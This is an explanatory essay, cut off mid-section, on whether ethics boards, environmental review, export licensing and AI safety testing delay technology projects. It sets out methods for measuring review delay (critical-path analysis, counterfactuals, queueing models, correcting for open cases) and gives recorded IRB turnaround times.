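# Does Ethics Review Slow Technology Programs? Measured Delay and Reported Delay

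## What review means and what the slowdown claim says

Many technology projects must pass a review gate, a check by someone outside the project team, before they can take their next step. A hospital may not enrol patients in a trial until an ethics board approves the plan, and a chipmaker may not ship certain processors to certain countries without a licence. Scientists, companies and politicians have long complained that such gates slow technology down, and opponents of safety review for artificial intelligence now say the same. But people use "slow down" to mean several things, and the gates differ considerably in who runs them and what happens after a refusal.

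### Five kinds of review

A research ethics board is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and it works under the Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies share for research they conduct or fund. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the health department's copy of the rule, requires a board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and if it rejects the study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. A single experienced reviewer can approve a low-risk study, but only a meeting of the full board can reject any study. The institution cannot overrule its board. For trials that the Food and Drug Administration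 oversees, eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* bars officials from approving a study that the IRB has not approved.

In US environmental review, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study a project's environmental effects before carrying out, funding or permitting it. The short form of the study is an environmental assessment. According to the statute's text on the government's govinfo site, an assessment ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision that the project needs the long form, an environmental impact statement (EIS).

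According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), finishing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies approval, although an agency may need the finished review before it can issue a permit. *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) adds that no challenger has ever overturned the substance of an agency's decision under the act. Challengers can, however, contest the quality of the study in court. Until this month, a court that found a flaw could cancel the approval and halt construction while the agency started over. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, lets courts only send the review back for correction and gives challengers 150 days to sue, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

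Export licensing is the most clear-cut of the five gates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides under the Export Administration Regulations whether a company may export goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. If BIS refuses, the company may not export the item, though it can respond to the objections and appeal.

An AI ethics board is a committee that a company or university sets up to judge its own AI research or products. It usually works under internal policy rather than statute, so the institution decides how much power it has. Some boards can block a grant or a launch, while others only advise. These boards exist partly because of a limit on IRBs. Under the Common Rule, an IRB should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A study can therefore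 pass an IRB and still raise the concerns that an AI ethics board exists to consider.

The last gate is safety testing of AI models before release. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, mostly under safety policies they wrote themselves, and may withhold a model if the results are bad. A safety hold is a decision by a developer or a government to withhold a finished or planned model until it meets a safety condition.

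The US government also has a part in this testing, though its powers are less clear. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing power. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this step proves the scheme is not really voluntary. The Center is an advocacy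 group critical of the administration, but its claim is hard to check from outside because the detailed framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it.

Strictly speaking, ethics review means judging whether a piece of work is morally acceptable, and only research ethics boards and AI ethics boards do that. The comparison also includes environmental review, export licensing and safety testing because they follow the same basic process (someone submits a case, waits and gets an answer) and have better records of the dates needed to test a claim about delay.

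### Four claims in one phrase

Politicians who complain about review rarely say which kind of slowness they mean. In a speech for a permitting bill, available on govinfo, Michigan congressman Tim Walberg said that the permitting process "delays critical energy, infrastructure, and manufacturing projects for years", which is a claim about finishing dates. In the debate on BAAJA, Bruce Westerman, who chairs the House Committee on Natural Resources, accused groups that sue over energy projects of "dragging out the process so long that American progress becomes cost-prohibitive", according to High Country News' *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws* (2026). He was talking about lawsuits, which come after the review, and about projects that never get built. The Next Web reported that President Trump rejected a draft AI order with a mandatory 90-day review over concerns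 that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", which is a worry about rivals catching up.

Underneath such statements lie four separate claims:

- Reviews take long.
- Reviews make projects finish later.
- The lost time costs more than the harm that review prevents.
- The prospect of review stops people from starting projects.

Each can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often useless for the next.

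### Reviews take long

This is the easiest claim to check because it needs only the date each case was submitted and the date a decision was issued. Elapsed review time is the number of calendar days between those dates, including days when the applicant was answering questions. Reviewer time is the part of that period when the case was with the reviewer.

Suppose a researcher submits a study on 1 March. The board sends back questions on 15 March, the researcher answers on 20 April, and the board approves the study on 30 April. The elapsed review time is 60 days, but the reviewer time is 24 days because it excludes the 36 days the researcher took to answer. A critic of the board might cite the elapsed time and the board's chair might cite the reviewer time, and both figures would be accurate.

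Dates like these give the recorded delay. Reported delay is what applicants state in surveys, complaints or testimony. The same researcher might honestly answer "about three months" in a survey, counting the weeks spent on forms before 1 March. Reported delay is useful because it can include this real work, which case files don't show. But people remember their worst case better than their typical one, those with a grievance are more likely to answer, and some have a stake in the result. When the two differ on how long reviews last, the dated record deserves more weight.

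But records have gaps too. *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports*, from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, describes a legal deadline of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment. Lead agencies must report to Congress each year on the reviews that missed their deadlines. Because these reports leave out every review that finished on time, they can't be used to work out how long a typical review takes.

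A "typical" review time can mean the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose five reviews last 10, 20, 20, 30 and 420 days. The median, the middle value in order of length, is 20 days. The mean, the total divided by the number of reviews, is 100 days, though four of the five applicants waited 30 days or less. The median is the better guide for an applicant who wants to know what to expect, while the mean is better for adding up all the time a review system takes, because it includes the full length of the longest review.

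Long cases also matter more when a study needs several approvals, which the median delay for a single board doesn't show. If one board in five is very slow and the boards' delays are unrelated, a study that needs approval from ten boards has about an 89% chance of meeting at least one slow board.

A full set of dated cases would be good evidence that reviews take long if the median were high, or if the median were modest but many cases were very long. It would count against the claim if the median were low and few cases were long. A few accounts of very slow reviews show only that slow cases exist. Judging whether reviews are long also requires a standard, such as a legal deadline or the length of comparable reviews elsewhere, because 60 days is long for reviewing a questionnaire but short for reviewing a dam.

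### Reviews make projects finish later

A long review does not necessarily delay a project. In most projects, some tasks can run at the same time, so the finishing date depends on the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order, called the critical path. A delay to a task off this path uses up slack without changing the finishing date.

The delay a review adds is how much later a project finishes than it would have without the review. If a wind farm's environmental review takes 24 months and its grid connection takes 36, and the two can run at the same time, the review adds no delay, though the owner may be frustrated by how long it takes. If the grid connection took only 18 months, the same review would delay the project by six months, because construction cannot begin until both are done. Nobody can observe the same project without the review, called the counterfactual, so researchers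 have to estimate it.

A short review can also cause a long delay. If an ecologist must count nesting birds in spring and the permit arrives two weeks after the season ends, the count is delayed by a year.

An AI developer that holds back a finished model for testing can usually keep building the next one. This causes release lag, where the public gets each model later, without causing development slowdown, where the next model is finished later. Release lag matters for patients or customers waiting for a product, while development slowdown matters more in a race between countries to build the most capable system. The 30 days in the federal scheme may delay release by less than 30 days if the developer would have spent some of that time preparing the launch anyway.

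The strongest support for this claim would be projects that had staff, money and equipment ready and were waiting only for the decision. Earlier finishing dates after a review got shorter would also support it, provided that similar projects with an unchanged review did not speed up too. Projects whose funding, grid connection or recruitment was still unfinished when approval arrived would count against it. The length of a review, however carefully measured, cannot show on its own whether the review slowed the project.

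### The lost time costs more than the harm prevented

If a review delays a product by two months, the delay alone doesn't show that the review was a mistake, because the product might have hurt somebody. How the delay compares with the possible harm depends on the value of the lost time, the size of the harm, and how much the review lowers the chance of that harm.

Suppose a review delays a program by two months, each month of delay costs $1 million, and the accident the review guards against would cost $500 million. Leaving aside fees and staff time, the review is worth having if it cuts the chance of the accident by more than 0.4 percentage points ($2 million divided by $500 million). Both sides of the AI debate could accept this calculation and still disagree about whether the review is worth having, because their estimates for the accident differ widely.

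Critics would have a good case if reviews rarely changed anything, or if reviewed and unreviewed projects of equal risk caused harm at the same rate. Their case would also be stronger if the lost time mattered a great deal, for instance where patients die waiting for a drug that works. Defenders could point to flaws that reviewers caught after the project team had missed them, or to a drop in injuries after review began. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get, because prevented accidents leave no record and the team might have found the flaw itself a week later.

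Assessments of review can also easily count the wrong harm. IRBs are not allowed to weigh long-range effects, so their benefit should show up as fewer injuries and abuses among research subjects, and it would be unfair to fault them for not making technology safer in general. In environmental review, the agency can approve the project whatever its study finds, so any benefit has to come from agencies and builders changing their plans because of what the study found or what they expected it to find.

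### The prospect of review stops projects from starting

A project that nobody starts has no submission date, so it will not appear in even the best case records. This makes the claim the hardest of the four to test. It may also be the one that would matter most if true.

Researchers can ask people which ideas they dropped and why. The answers are reported evidence, with the weaknesses described above, and people can easily remember a dropped idea as better than it was. A more reliable approach is to count project starts before and after a rule changes and compare them with starts in a place where the rule stayed the same.

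Exemptions offer another way to test the claim. The Common Rule exempts studies such as surveys in which nobody could readily identify the respondents, and brief, harmless and painless experiments on adults who agree to take part. If researchers design studies to avoid review, many studies should fall just within these limits, including some that would have been more useful outside them, such as anonymous surveys where the obvious next step was to follow the same people for a year. Finding no such cluster would be evidence against the claim, as would finding no change in the number of studies started after a rule tightened.

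Even an accurate count of abandoned projects would combine different kinds of cases. Some projects will have moved to another country or funder, which is a loss to one place but perhaps not to the world. Reviewers would have refused others, and deterring those is part of the purpose of review. A researcher who answers "we gave up because of the ethics board" may have abandoned a harmless study because of paperwork, or a dangerous one that no board would have approved.

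## How to measure the delay a review causes

To measure how much later a project finished because of a review, an analyst needs the dates in the case file, the project's schedule and an estimate of what would have happened without the review. The procedure has six steps, and their order matters because an error in the dates affects every later figure.

### Step 1: Choose the clock

In the earlier example, a researcher submitted a study on 1 March and got approval on 30 April, after spending 36 days on the board's questions. Suppose also that she began filling in the board's forms on 1 February, that the board's office registered her application on 5 March, and that the approval required a small correction to the consent form. She could not enrol anyone until the office accepted the correction on 14 May.

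| Clock | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft to first permitted action | 1 February | 14 May | 102 |
| Elapsed review time | 1 March | 30 April | 60 |
| Registration to decision | 5 March | 30 April | 56 |
| Reviewer time | 1 March | 30 April, less 36 days with the applicant | 24 |

All four figures are correct, and the longest is more than four times the shortest. Reviewer time is the right figure for judging whether the board works quickly. The delay to a project should be measured up to the day the applicant may act, and it should include the time spent answering questions, because without the review nobody would have asked them. The exception is a question about something the project needed anyway, such as a missing drug-supply contract. During preparation, filling in the board's forms is work that the review created, but writing the study plan isn't, since nobody can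 run a trial without one.

Official deadlines often leave out time that applicants count. *Part 750* of the US export rules requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to resolve a licence application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days of entering it in its electronic system. The count excludes time spent waiting for the applicant's answers, consulting other governments where a treaty arrangement requires it, and checking the foreign buyer if officials request and report the check promptly. An application can therefore be open for five months and still meet the 90-day limit.

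The count also restarts when BIS returns an application because of a serious deficiency and the company resubmits it, because BIS treats the resubmission as a new application. Suppose BIS registers an application on 1 March and returns it on 10 May, the company resubmits it on 20 May, and BIS registers it that day and issues the licence on 30 June. The official processing time is 41 days, but the company has waited 121. An analyst who wants the company's figure has to link the two applications, which is tedious but usually possible if the records include the exporter, the buyer and the item.

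It also matters whether "days" means calendar days or working days. A 60-day task takes about two months if people work seven days a week, but 84 calendar days, or about three months, if they work five. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the schedule for a pilot of identity cards for transport workers wrongly treated 259 of 302 tasks as if people worked seven days a week.

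### Step 2: Find the critical path

After measuring how long the review took, the next step is to find out what else the project was waiting for. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* for schedules defines float as the time a task can slip before the finishing date moves. In GAO's model schedule for building a house, the longest chain of tasks in one phase takes 13 working days. An inspection of the heating and ventilation work is not on that chain and has two days of float, so the inspector could come two days late without delaying anything.

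The added delay follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a review takes R days and runs beside other necessary work that takes W days, both starting on the same day. With the review, the next stage can begin when the longer of the two is done. Without it, the next stage can begin after W days. The difference is

added delay = max(0, R − W)

which means R minus W, or zero if that would be negative. For a review of 60 days:

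- If the other work takes 80 days, the review adds nothing.
- If the other work takes 40 days, the review adds 20 days.
- If the review can start only when the other work is finished, it adds all 60 days.

Many real cases fall between the last two. If the applicant submits on day S of the other work, the review ends on day S + R and the added delay is max(0, S + R − W). With 40 days of other work, a 60-day review adds 50 days if the applicant submits on day 30, compared with 20 if they submit on day 0. Submitting earlier could recover the extra 30 days, as could a faster review. But applicants can't always submit earlier. A hospital can submit a study plan while it is still hiring nurses, whereas an AI developer can't submit a finished model for testing before training it.

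The formula has to be applied to each project separately, because applying it to averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all reviews take 30 days, half take 90, and the other work always takes 60. The average review takes 60 days, so the formula applied to averages gives a delay of zero. But the quick reviews add nothing and the slow ones add 30 days each, so the average delay is 15 days. Critics of review have a fair point that reviews of unpredictable length can delay projects more than reviews that always take the same time, even when the average length is the same.

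Uncertain timing also matters more when several paths meet, as with the study that needed approval from ten boards. GAO calls this merge bias. Private tasks that must finish before a launch also cause it, so it is not specific to reviews.

The delay from overlapping reviews is easy to count twice. Suppose an ethics review takes 60 days, a radiation safety review takes 50 and the other work takes 40, all starting on the same day. The two reviews together add 20 days, but applying the formula to each and summing the results gives 30. Abolishing only the ethics review would save 10 days, because the radiation review would still run until day 50, and abolishing only the radiation review would save nothing. A government that removes one review and sees little improvement may wrongly conclude that reviews don't delay projects.

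Construction lawyers have developed rules for measuring delay because a builder who finishes late often owes the client damages, unless the client caused the delay. The Society of Construction Law's *SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a British guide to such disputes, recommends giving the builder extra time only to the extent that the client's delay uses up the remaining float and pushes back completion. The protocol distinguishes delay from disruption, which is a loss of productivity, whether or not the work is on the critical path. A review that adds no days can still disrupt a project, for instance if engineers spend two weeks preparing documents for it. The cost of that work belongs in the budget, not in the count of days.

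### Step 3: Build the counterfactual

For a single project, the original plan is the simplest counterfactual but a poor one, because plans are usually optimistic. The US Department of Veterans Affairs was supposed to take over a new medical centre in Las Vegas by 29 August 2011 and did so on 14 December. GAO attributed the delay to problems with steel and changes to the equipment. If a slow permit had also been pending that autumn, someone comparing the plan with the outcome could have blamed the permit for the whole three and a half months.

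Expert forecasts are not necessarily much better. GAO interviewed 14 people who knew the project and simulated the remaining work. It expected the handover between 1 March and 17 May 2012 and gave the actual handover date no more than a 10% chance. Estimates of when a project would have finished should include a range, but few published ones do.

A better method for a single project is to draw up a schedule of what actually happened, including which tasks depended on which, then remove the review and work out the new finishing date. The Society of Construction Law calls this collapsed as-built, or "but-for", analysis. Few projects have a detailed enough schedule, so analysts have to reconstruct the links between tasks themselves. The finishing date also can't move earlier than the next-longest path allows, so removing one of two overlapping reviews seems to save little. The Society warns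 that delay analysis is rarely precise to within a few days, so a claimed delay of three days on a two-year project is too small to be worth disputing.

An analyst with records of many projects can compare groups of projects instead of reconstructing schedules. In any such comparison, the outcome should be the date when the project finished or reached a fixed milestone, such as enrolling the first patient, not the length of the review.

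**Before-and-after comparisons.** Suppose a board stops sending low-risk studies to a full meeting, and the median time from submission to first patient falls from 120 days to 90. The new rule may have caused the drop, but so may other changes that year, such as fewer submissions or more research nurses at the hospital. Applicants who know that an easier rule is coming may also hold back their studies until it starts, which changes the mix of cases before and after the change. Finally, institutions tend to reform after an unusually bad year, when delays would probably have fallen anyway.

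**Comparison groups.** Comparing the reformed board with a similar one that kept its old rules can help separate the reform's effect from other changes. If the reformed board's median fell by 30 days while the other board's fell by 12, from 118 to 106, then 12 of the 30 days were probably due to something that affected both boards, and the analyst can attribute the other 18 to the reform. This works only if the two medians would have changed by about the same amount without the reform, so the analyst should check whether they moved together in earlier years. Applicants may also move from the unreformed board to the reformed one, which would shorten the unreformed board's queue and make the reform look less useful than it was.

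**Exempt against non-exempt cases.** This method compares projects that had to undergo review with projects that the rules exempted. The rules exempt projects because they are simple, and simple projects finish sooner. An anonymous survey will finish years before a drug trial with or without an ethics board. Comparing only projects near the boundary helps, for example those just above and just below a size limit. But the applicants who trim a project to fit under the limit may be the ones in the greatest hurry.

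An agency that has two acceptable review routes for low-risk cases could avoid most of these problems by assigning each case to a route at random and comparing the finishing dates. That would measure the difference between the two routes rather than between review and no review, but agencies often have to choose between routes.

These comparisons can also produce a negative delay, which the max(0, R − W) formula cannot. If reviewers find a design error that would have forced the team to rebuild something later, the project finishes earlier than it would have without the review. An analyst who sets every negative result to zero, or discards it as an error, will overstate the average delay.

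### Step 4: Check capacity

Suppose the analysis does find added delay. Critics will usually blame the rule that requires the review, but the cause may be that too few people are doing the reviewing. Queueing theory shows how much this can matter. The simplest standard model, known as M/M/1, has one reviewer who takes cases in order, with cases arriving at random and needing varying amounts of work. If the reviewer can handle μ cases a month and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is

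mean time = 1/(μ − λ) months

so the spare capacity, μ minus λ, determines the wait. With a capacity of 100 cases a month and a 30-day month:

| Cases arriving a month | Mean time to decision | Average number of open cases | Mean time if each case needs 5% more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 | 2 days |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 | 126 days |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 | The queue grows without limit |

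Going from 80 to 99 arrivals a month, an increase of less than a quarter, makes the wait twenty times as long without any change in the rules. The last column shows the effect of a rule change, such as a new form that adds 5% to the work on each case and cuts the reviewer's capacity to about 95.2 cases a month. The wait would hardly change at the office with 80 arrivals, but at the office with 95 it would grow from six days to about four months, and applicants would no doubt blame the form for the delay.

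A small increase in staff can likewise shorten the delay a great deal. If the office with 99 arrivals increased its capacity by a tenth, from 100 to 110, the mean time would fall from 30 days to under three. It would be hard for a deregulation bill to cut that office's delay as much without exempting many cases.

The model is useful for showing how waits respond, but not for forecasting them. Real offices have several reviewers, and applicants give up or go elsewhere when waits get long. A queue running that close to capacity would also take years to settle at its long-run average. Some waiting is unrelated to capacity. If a committee meets every 30 days and submissions arrive evenly, the average submission waits 15 days for the next meeting, even if the committee has almost no work.

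An analyst needs monthly counts of submissions, decisions and open cases to tell a staffing problem from a problem with the rule. If waits grow after submissions rise, while the rule and the work per case stay the same, the likely cause is staffing. The analyst can also use these counts to check published averages. When the caseload is steady, the average number of open cases equals the number of cases arriving each month multiplied by the mean number of months a case stays open (Little's law). An office that receives 50 cases a month and usually has 100 open must keep cases open for about two months on average. If its annual report gives a mean of 20 days, that figure is based on a different measure of time or leaves something out.

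### Step 5: Correct for open cases

Open cases distort both recorded and reported delay, in opposite directions.

The usual error in measuring delay from records is to leave out unfinished cases. Suppose a board receives ten cases on 1 January, and nine take 30 days while one takes 300. The true mean is 57 days, but an average published on 31 March would be 30 days because the slow case is still open. This hardly matters in an office that has run steadily for years, since old slow cases keep finishing and entering the average. It matters a great deal for a new program, a growing caseload, or any table that groups cases by year of submission, where the most recent year will nearly always look the quickest.

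Clearing a backlog can make an office look slower in a year when it got faster. An office might decide 100 new cases in 20 days each and, in the same year, close 20 old ones that had been open for 400 days. Its average for the year would be 83 days. If it had closed only new cases the year before, at 30 days each, its published average would have nearly tripled.

The best correction is to follow all the cases submitted in a given period until every one has an outcome. When that would take too long, there is a method from medical research, called survival analysis, for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. It uses an open case as evidence that the case took at least as long as it has already been open. Take ten cases:

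- The board decided four of them after 20 days.
- Two are still open after 25 days.
- The board decided two after 40 days.
- Two are still open after 60 days.

The median of the six finished cases is 20 days. Survival analysis also counts the four unfinished cases. On day 20, the board decided four of the ten cases, which left 60% open. Only four cases had been observed for 40 days, and the board decided two of them on day 40, which cut the estimated share still open by half, to 30%. That share first falls below half on day 40, so the estimated median is 40 days. The method assumes that recent cases are much like older ones, which would be wrong if, say, many easy cases had just come in.

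Surveys of people whose cases are still open err in the opposite direction and overstate the delay. A 300-day case is open on ten times as many days as a 30-day case, so a survey on any given day is ten times as likely to include it. In the example with a true mean of 57 days, the slow cases are a tenth of all submissions but 53% of the cases open on a typical day. The average full length of all the cases open on such a day is the mean of the squared lengths divided by the mean length, which is 9,810 divided by 57, or 172 days. That is three times the true mean, even if every answer is accurate.

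People with open cases can report only how long they have waited so far. On average that is half the full length of their cases, or 86 days, which is still 50% longer than the true mean. A survey should therefore sample everyone who submitted in a given period, whether or not their case has ended. Trade associations that ask their members how long they have been waiting rarely do this, and members without a pending case have little reason to reply.

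### Step 6: Ask why waits feel longer than they are

Even with a proper sample, people may misremember how long they waited. The management writer David Maister set out much of the common wisdom on this in *The Psychology of Waiting Lines* (1985). The Star Tribune's list of his propositions includes the ideas that waits seem longer if nobody explains them and shorter if they seem fair. These were plausible claims more than findings. In *Managing perceptions of waiting times in service queues* (1996), Jones and Peppiatt observed that researchers had rarely tested whether perceived and actual waits differ.

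Antonides, Verhoef and van Aalst (2000), in *Consumer Perception and Evaluation of Waiting Time*, recruited shoppers in Dutch cities to phone for a brochure, controlled how long each caller stayed on hold, and asked them to estimate the wait in seconds. In the first experiment, with 179 people, callers to a free number judged a 10-second wait at 29 seconds and a 180-second wait at 212. Callers overestimated on average, but the proportional error shrank as the wait got longer. Doubling the real wait raised the perceived wait by only about 79%.

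The second experiment had 236 people and tested ways of filling the time. Callers who waited in silence for 40, 80 and 120 seconds gave average estimates of 83, 153 and 207 seconds. Those who heard a message stating the expected wait gave average estimates of 67, 120 and 140. Music and announcements of the caller's place in the queue made no reliable difference. The message announced waits of one, two and three minutes, all longer than the real ones, and the first two estimates almost match the announcements, so some callers may have repeated what they had heard. Ethics board applicants could do the same in a survey if the board's website says that reviews take about eight weeks.

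Bus passengers make a similar error outside the laboratory. Fan, Guthrie and Levinson (2016), in *Perception of Waiting Time at Transit Stops and Stations*, surveyed passengers and filmed them waiting, to compare each answer with the real wait. The data came from 36 stops and stations around Minneapolis and St. Paul, according to the University of Minnesota's *Transit shelters and other amenities affect perceived wait times*. The same researchers' *Waiting time perceptions at transit stops and stations* reports that most waits at stops with no amenities seemed at least 1.3 times as long as they were. Benches and shelters reduced the error. *Closing the gap between perceived and actual waiting times*, a field experiment at a company's call centre, found that callers with urgent problems overestimated their waits more than other callers did.

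It would be a mistake to divide a six-month review by 1.3, or by the factor of two from the silent phone calls. Those waits lasted minutes, and in the Dutch experiments the proportional error was already shrinking by the third minute. Over months, people also have emails and calendars to consult. The direction of the error seems more likely to carry over, as do the conditions that make it worse, silence and urgency. An applicant faces both when a licensing office sends no word for ten weeks while a customer threatens to buy elsewhere.

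Complaints about waiting sometimes reflect how people were treated rather than how long they waited. Spechbach, Rochat and colleagues (2019), in *Patients’ time perception in the waiting room of an ambulatory emergency unit*, questioned 509 patients in Geneva. On average, the patients waited 78 minutes, had expected to wait 95, and thought 65 reasonable. About a third called the wait long or very long. Patients who did not feel forgotten, and those who believed the staff had judged the urgency of their case correctly, were more likely to call it short, even after the researchers allowed for the actual wait. The study can't establish which came first, since annoyance at a long wait may make a patient feel forgotten. Still, someone who says an ethics board took too long might be complaining that it never answered the phone, and hiring a receptionist would cost less than changing the law.

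Asking applicants for dates instead of durations avoids much of the trouble. In *Concordance of self-reported and medical chart information on cancer diagnosis and treatment*, 93.5% of breast cancer patients gave the same month and year of diagnosis as their medical records. Patients' dates for the start of chemotherapy differed from the records by 1.6 days on average. Few applicants remember when they submitted a form as well as patients remember when they were diagnosed with cancer, but most can find the date in their email.

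People also misidentify the cause of a delay. A project team usually notices the last gate it had to pass, because the gate has a name, an official date and somebody outside the team to be angry with. The team's own late start has none of these. GAO's house-building example shows how a schedule can produce the same mistake without any anger. The heating inspection has two days of float. Suppose the builder's own company needs two days for paperwork after the inspection. The paperwork uses up the float, so the scheduling software lists the inspection as critical, with no mention of the paperwork. A manager who reads the list will press the inspector to hurry and gain nothing.

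The house example is invented, so it shows how people can blame the wrong cause for a delay, but not how often they do. For a real project, a list of what else was unfinished when the approval arrived is better evidence of what caused the delay than the team's memory.

### A checklist for published figures

Most of these errors leave some trace in the published number or in the text around it.

| Error | What to look for in the published figure |
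|---|---|
| Unstated clock | An average with no start or end point, or "days" without "calendar" or "working" |
| Resubmissions counted as new cases | Short average times, with many cases returned or withdrawn |
| Length of review treated as delay | A total of "days lost" that equals the number of reviews times their average length |
| Overlapping reviews counted twice | Delays for separate reviews that add up to more than the whole project's delay |
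| Optimistic counterfactual | A delay measured against the original plan |
| No comparison group | A before-and-after change with nothing about places where the rule stayed the same |
| Too few reviewers, blamed on the rule | Waits that rise with submissions while the rule stays the same |
| Missing open cases | A sharp improvement in the latest year, and no count of cases still open |
| Backlog clearance mistaken for slower review | Average times that jump in a year when the number of decisions also jumps |
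| Pending-case bias | A survey of people who are "currently waiting" |
| Impressions in place of dates | Answers that cluster at round numbers such as three, six and twelve months |
| Blaming the last gate | A review named as the cause, with no dates for funding, contracts or hiring |

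## How long research ethics boards take

Research ethics boards usually decide low-risk studies within a few weeks and riskier ones within one to three months, but a minority of applications take far longer. These waits don't necessarily delay the project. In the best-documented example, the opening of cancer trials, ethics review took less time than two of the other steps.

### The path of an application

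An application takes one of three routes, depending on the risk to participants. Exempt studies, such as anonymous surveys, need only an administrative check. Studies with minimal risk, such as those that collect saliva or a little blood, get expedited review by a single reviewer. Riskier studies, including every trial that tests a treatment, go to a meeting of the full board. These typical examples come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants academic researchers to be free to choose their board.

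Staff in the board's office may first check the application for missing documents and obvious questions. In *IRBs contribute to study delays, but there are many other factors* (2006), Alan Sugar, who chaired the New England Institutional Review Board, said that without this pre-review a missing item adds at least a week. The application then waits for a board meeting. Norman Goldfarb, who edited a journal on clinical research practice, estimated in the same article that a board that meets monthly needs ten days before each meeting and ten after it. Adding the 30-day cycle gives 50 days, but the average should be nearer 35, because the average wait for a monthly meeting is 15 days. If the board wants changes, Goldfarb added, the process takes another 40 days or more.

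*Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* reports that more than 90% of the protocols (detailed study plans) submitted to a university and hospital committee in Maputo needed a correction or more information. On average, the committee first discussed a protocol 16 days after submission and sent its comments 7 days later. Investigators then took 36 days to reply, more than half of the total time, and the committee took 3 more days to approve. The whole process averaged 56 days, or 161 if a national committee also had to review the study. Both averages leave out 47 of the 309 protocols, which were still pending.

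Many studies also need side reviews. A biosafety committee checks work with hazardous biological material, a radiation safety committee checks extra scans, and a scientific review committee judges whether the study is well designed. In a coverage analysis, billing staff work out which procedures insurers should pay for and which the study must fund. *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics Prior to the 2019 Implementation* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019), a RAND survey of board staff and investigators, found that many institutions use the ethics board as a checkpoint to make sure the other reviews are done. An application can therefore sit with the ethics board while another committee finishes its review.

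### Recorded times

Some universities publish their boards' times. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 in Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) separate the board's time from the investigator's:

| Route | Decisions | Median days to decision (range) | Median days with board (range) | Median days with investigator (range) | Days within which 75% were decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
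| Full board | 9 | 22 (1–109) | 21 (1–56) | 1 (0–53) | 41 |
| Expedited | 32 | 5 (0–108) | 5 (0–40) | 0 (0–101) | 11 |
| Exempt | 81 | 7 (0–50) | 7 (0–50) | 0 (0–0) | 17 |

In the typical study, the application spent nearly all of the wait with the board. In the slowest cases, the investigator had it for much of the time. The longest expedited review took 108 days, but no expedited application spent more than 40 days with the board, so the investigator must have had that one for at least 68. The longest full-board review took 109 days. No full-board application spent more than 56 days with the board or more than 53 with the investigator, so this one must have reached both maximums.

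Other institutions are slower. According to UT Southwestern's *New Study Median Turnaround Time*, the medical centre's monthly medians between December 2023 and December 2024 ranged from 38 to 85 calendar days for full-board studies, 24 to 51 for expedited studies and 9 to 25 for exempt ones. The full-board median went from 49 days in September to 85 in October and back to 49 in November, so a single month's figure can be unrepresentative. The University at Buffalo's *Median IRB Review Times* uses two-year running medians, which avoid this problem and include the time investigators spend on clarifications. In New South Wales, Australia, reviews in 2012 took an average of 77 days, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers, according to Hunter's *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (2015).

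Nesom, Petrof and Moore surveyed 55 directors of boards across the United States for *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*. The best predictor of a board's speed was how much biomedical research, especially drug research, it received. The directors described their own boards, so this is reported evidence and comes only from the reviewers' side.

The University of California has a much more detailed record. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, examined 807 drug and device trials at five campuses. They split each approval into an administrative stage, before the office sent the application to a committee, and a committee stage.

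In the first stage, offices with more protocols per employee were slower, and those with more certified staff were faster. In the second stage, three of the 15 committees handled 30% of the trials but accounted for 82% of the extreme delays. Their median time was 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other 12. All 15 worked under the same federal rules and university policies, so the rules alone can't explain the difference.

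Side reviews had the largest effect on the total time. The median approval took 81 days for trials with a biosafety review, 77 for those with a scientific review and 73 for those with a coverage analysis. Complicated trials have more side reviews and would probably take longer anyway, but the campuses also differed in how many they required. At two campuses, half the trials had three or more side reviews and the median approval took 85 days, compared with 15% and 58 days at the other three. The difference persisted among large late-stage trials run at several sites, so Caligiuri and colleagues suspected that the campuses interpreted the same policy differently.

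Side reviews can also hold up a study after the board has approved it. At the San Diego campus, they added a median of 36 days between the board's approval and the release of the consent form, according to *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board performance*.

The California study counted only trials that a board received and approved during 2014. A trial submitted on 1 January could take a year and still count, but one submitted on 1 September had to be approved within 121 days. The median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, which Caligiuri and colleagues presented as a benefit of regular feedback to the boards. But leaving out unfinished cases would make later submissions look faster even if no board had improved. Some of the gain may be real, but these figures can't show how much.

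*Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* handles open cases better because its comparison includes protocols still under review. After seven sites introduced new scientific review committees, the median ethics board review time rose from 24 days to 30, excluding time with the investigator. About 40% of protocols finished review within 22 days both before and after the change, so the slowdown affected the rest.

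### The same protocol at different boards
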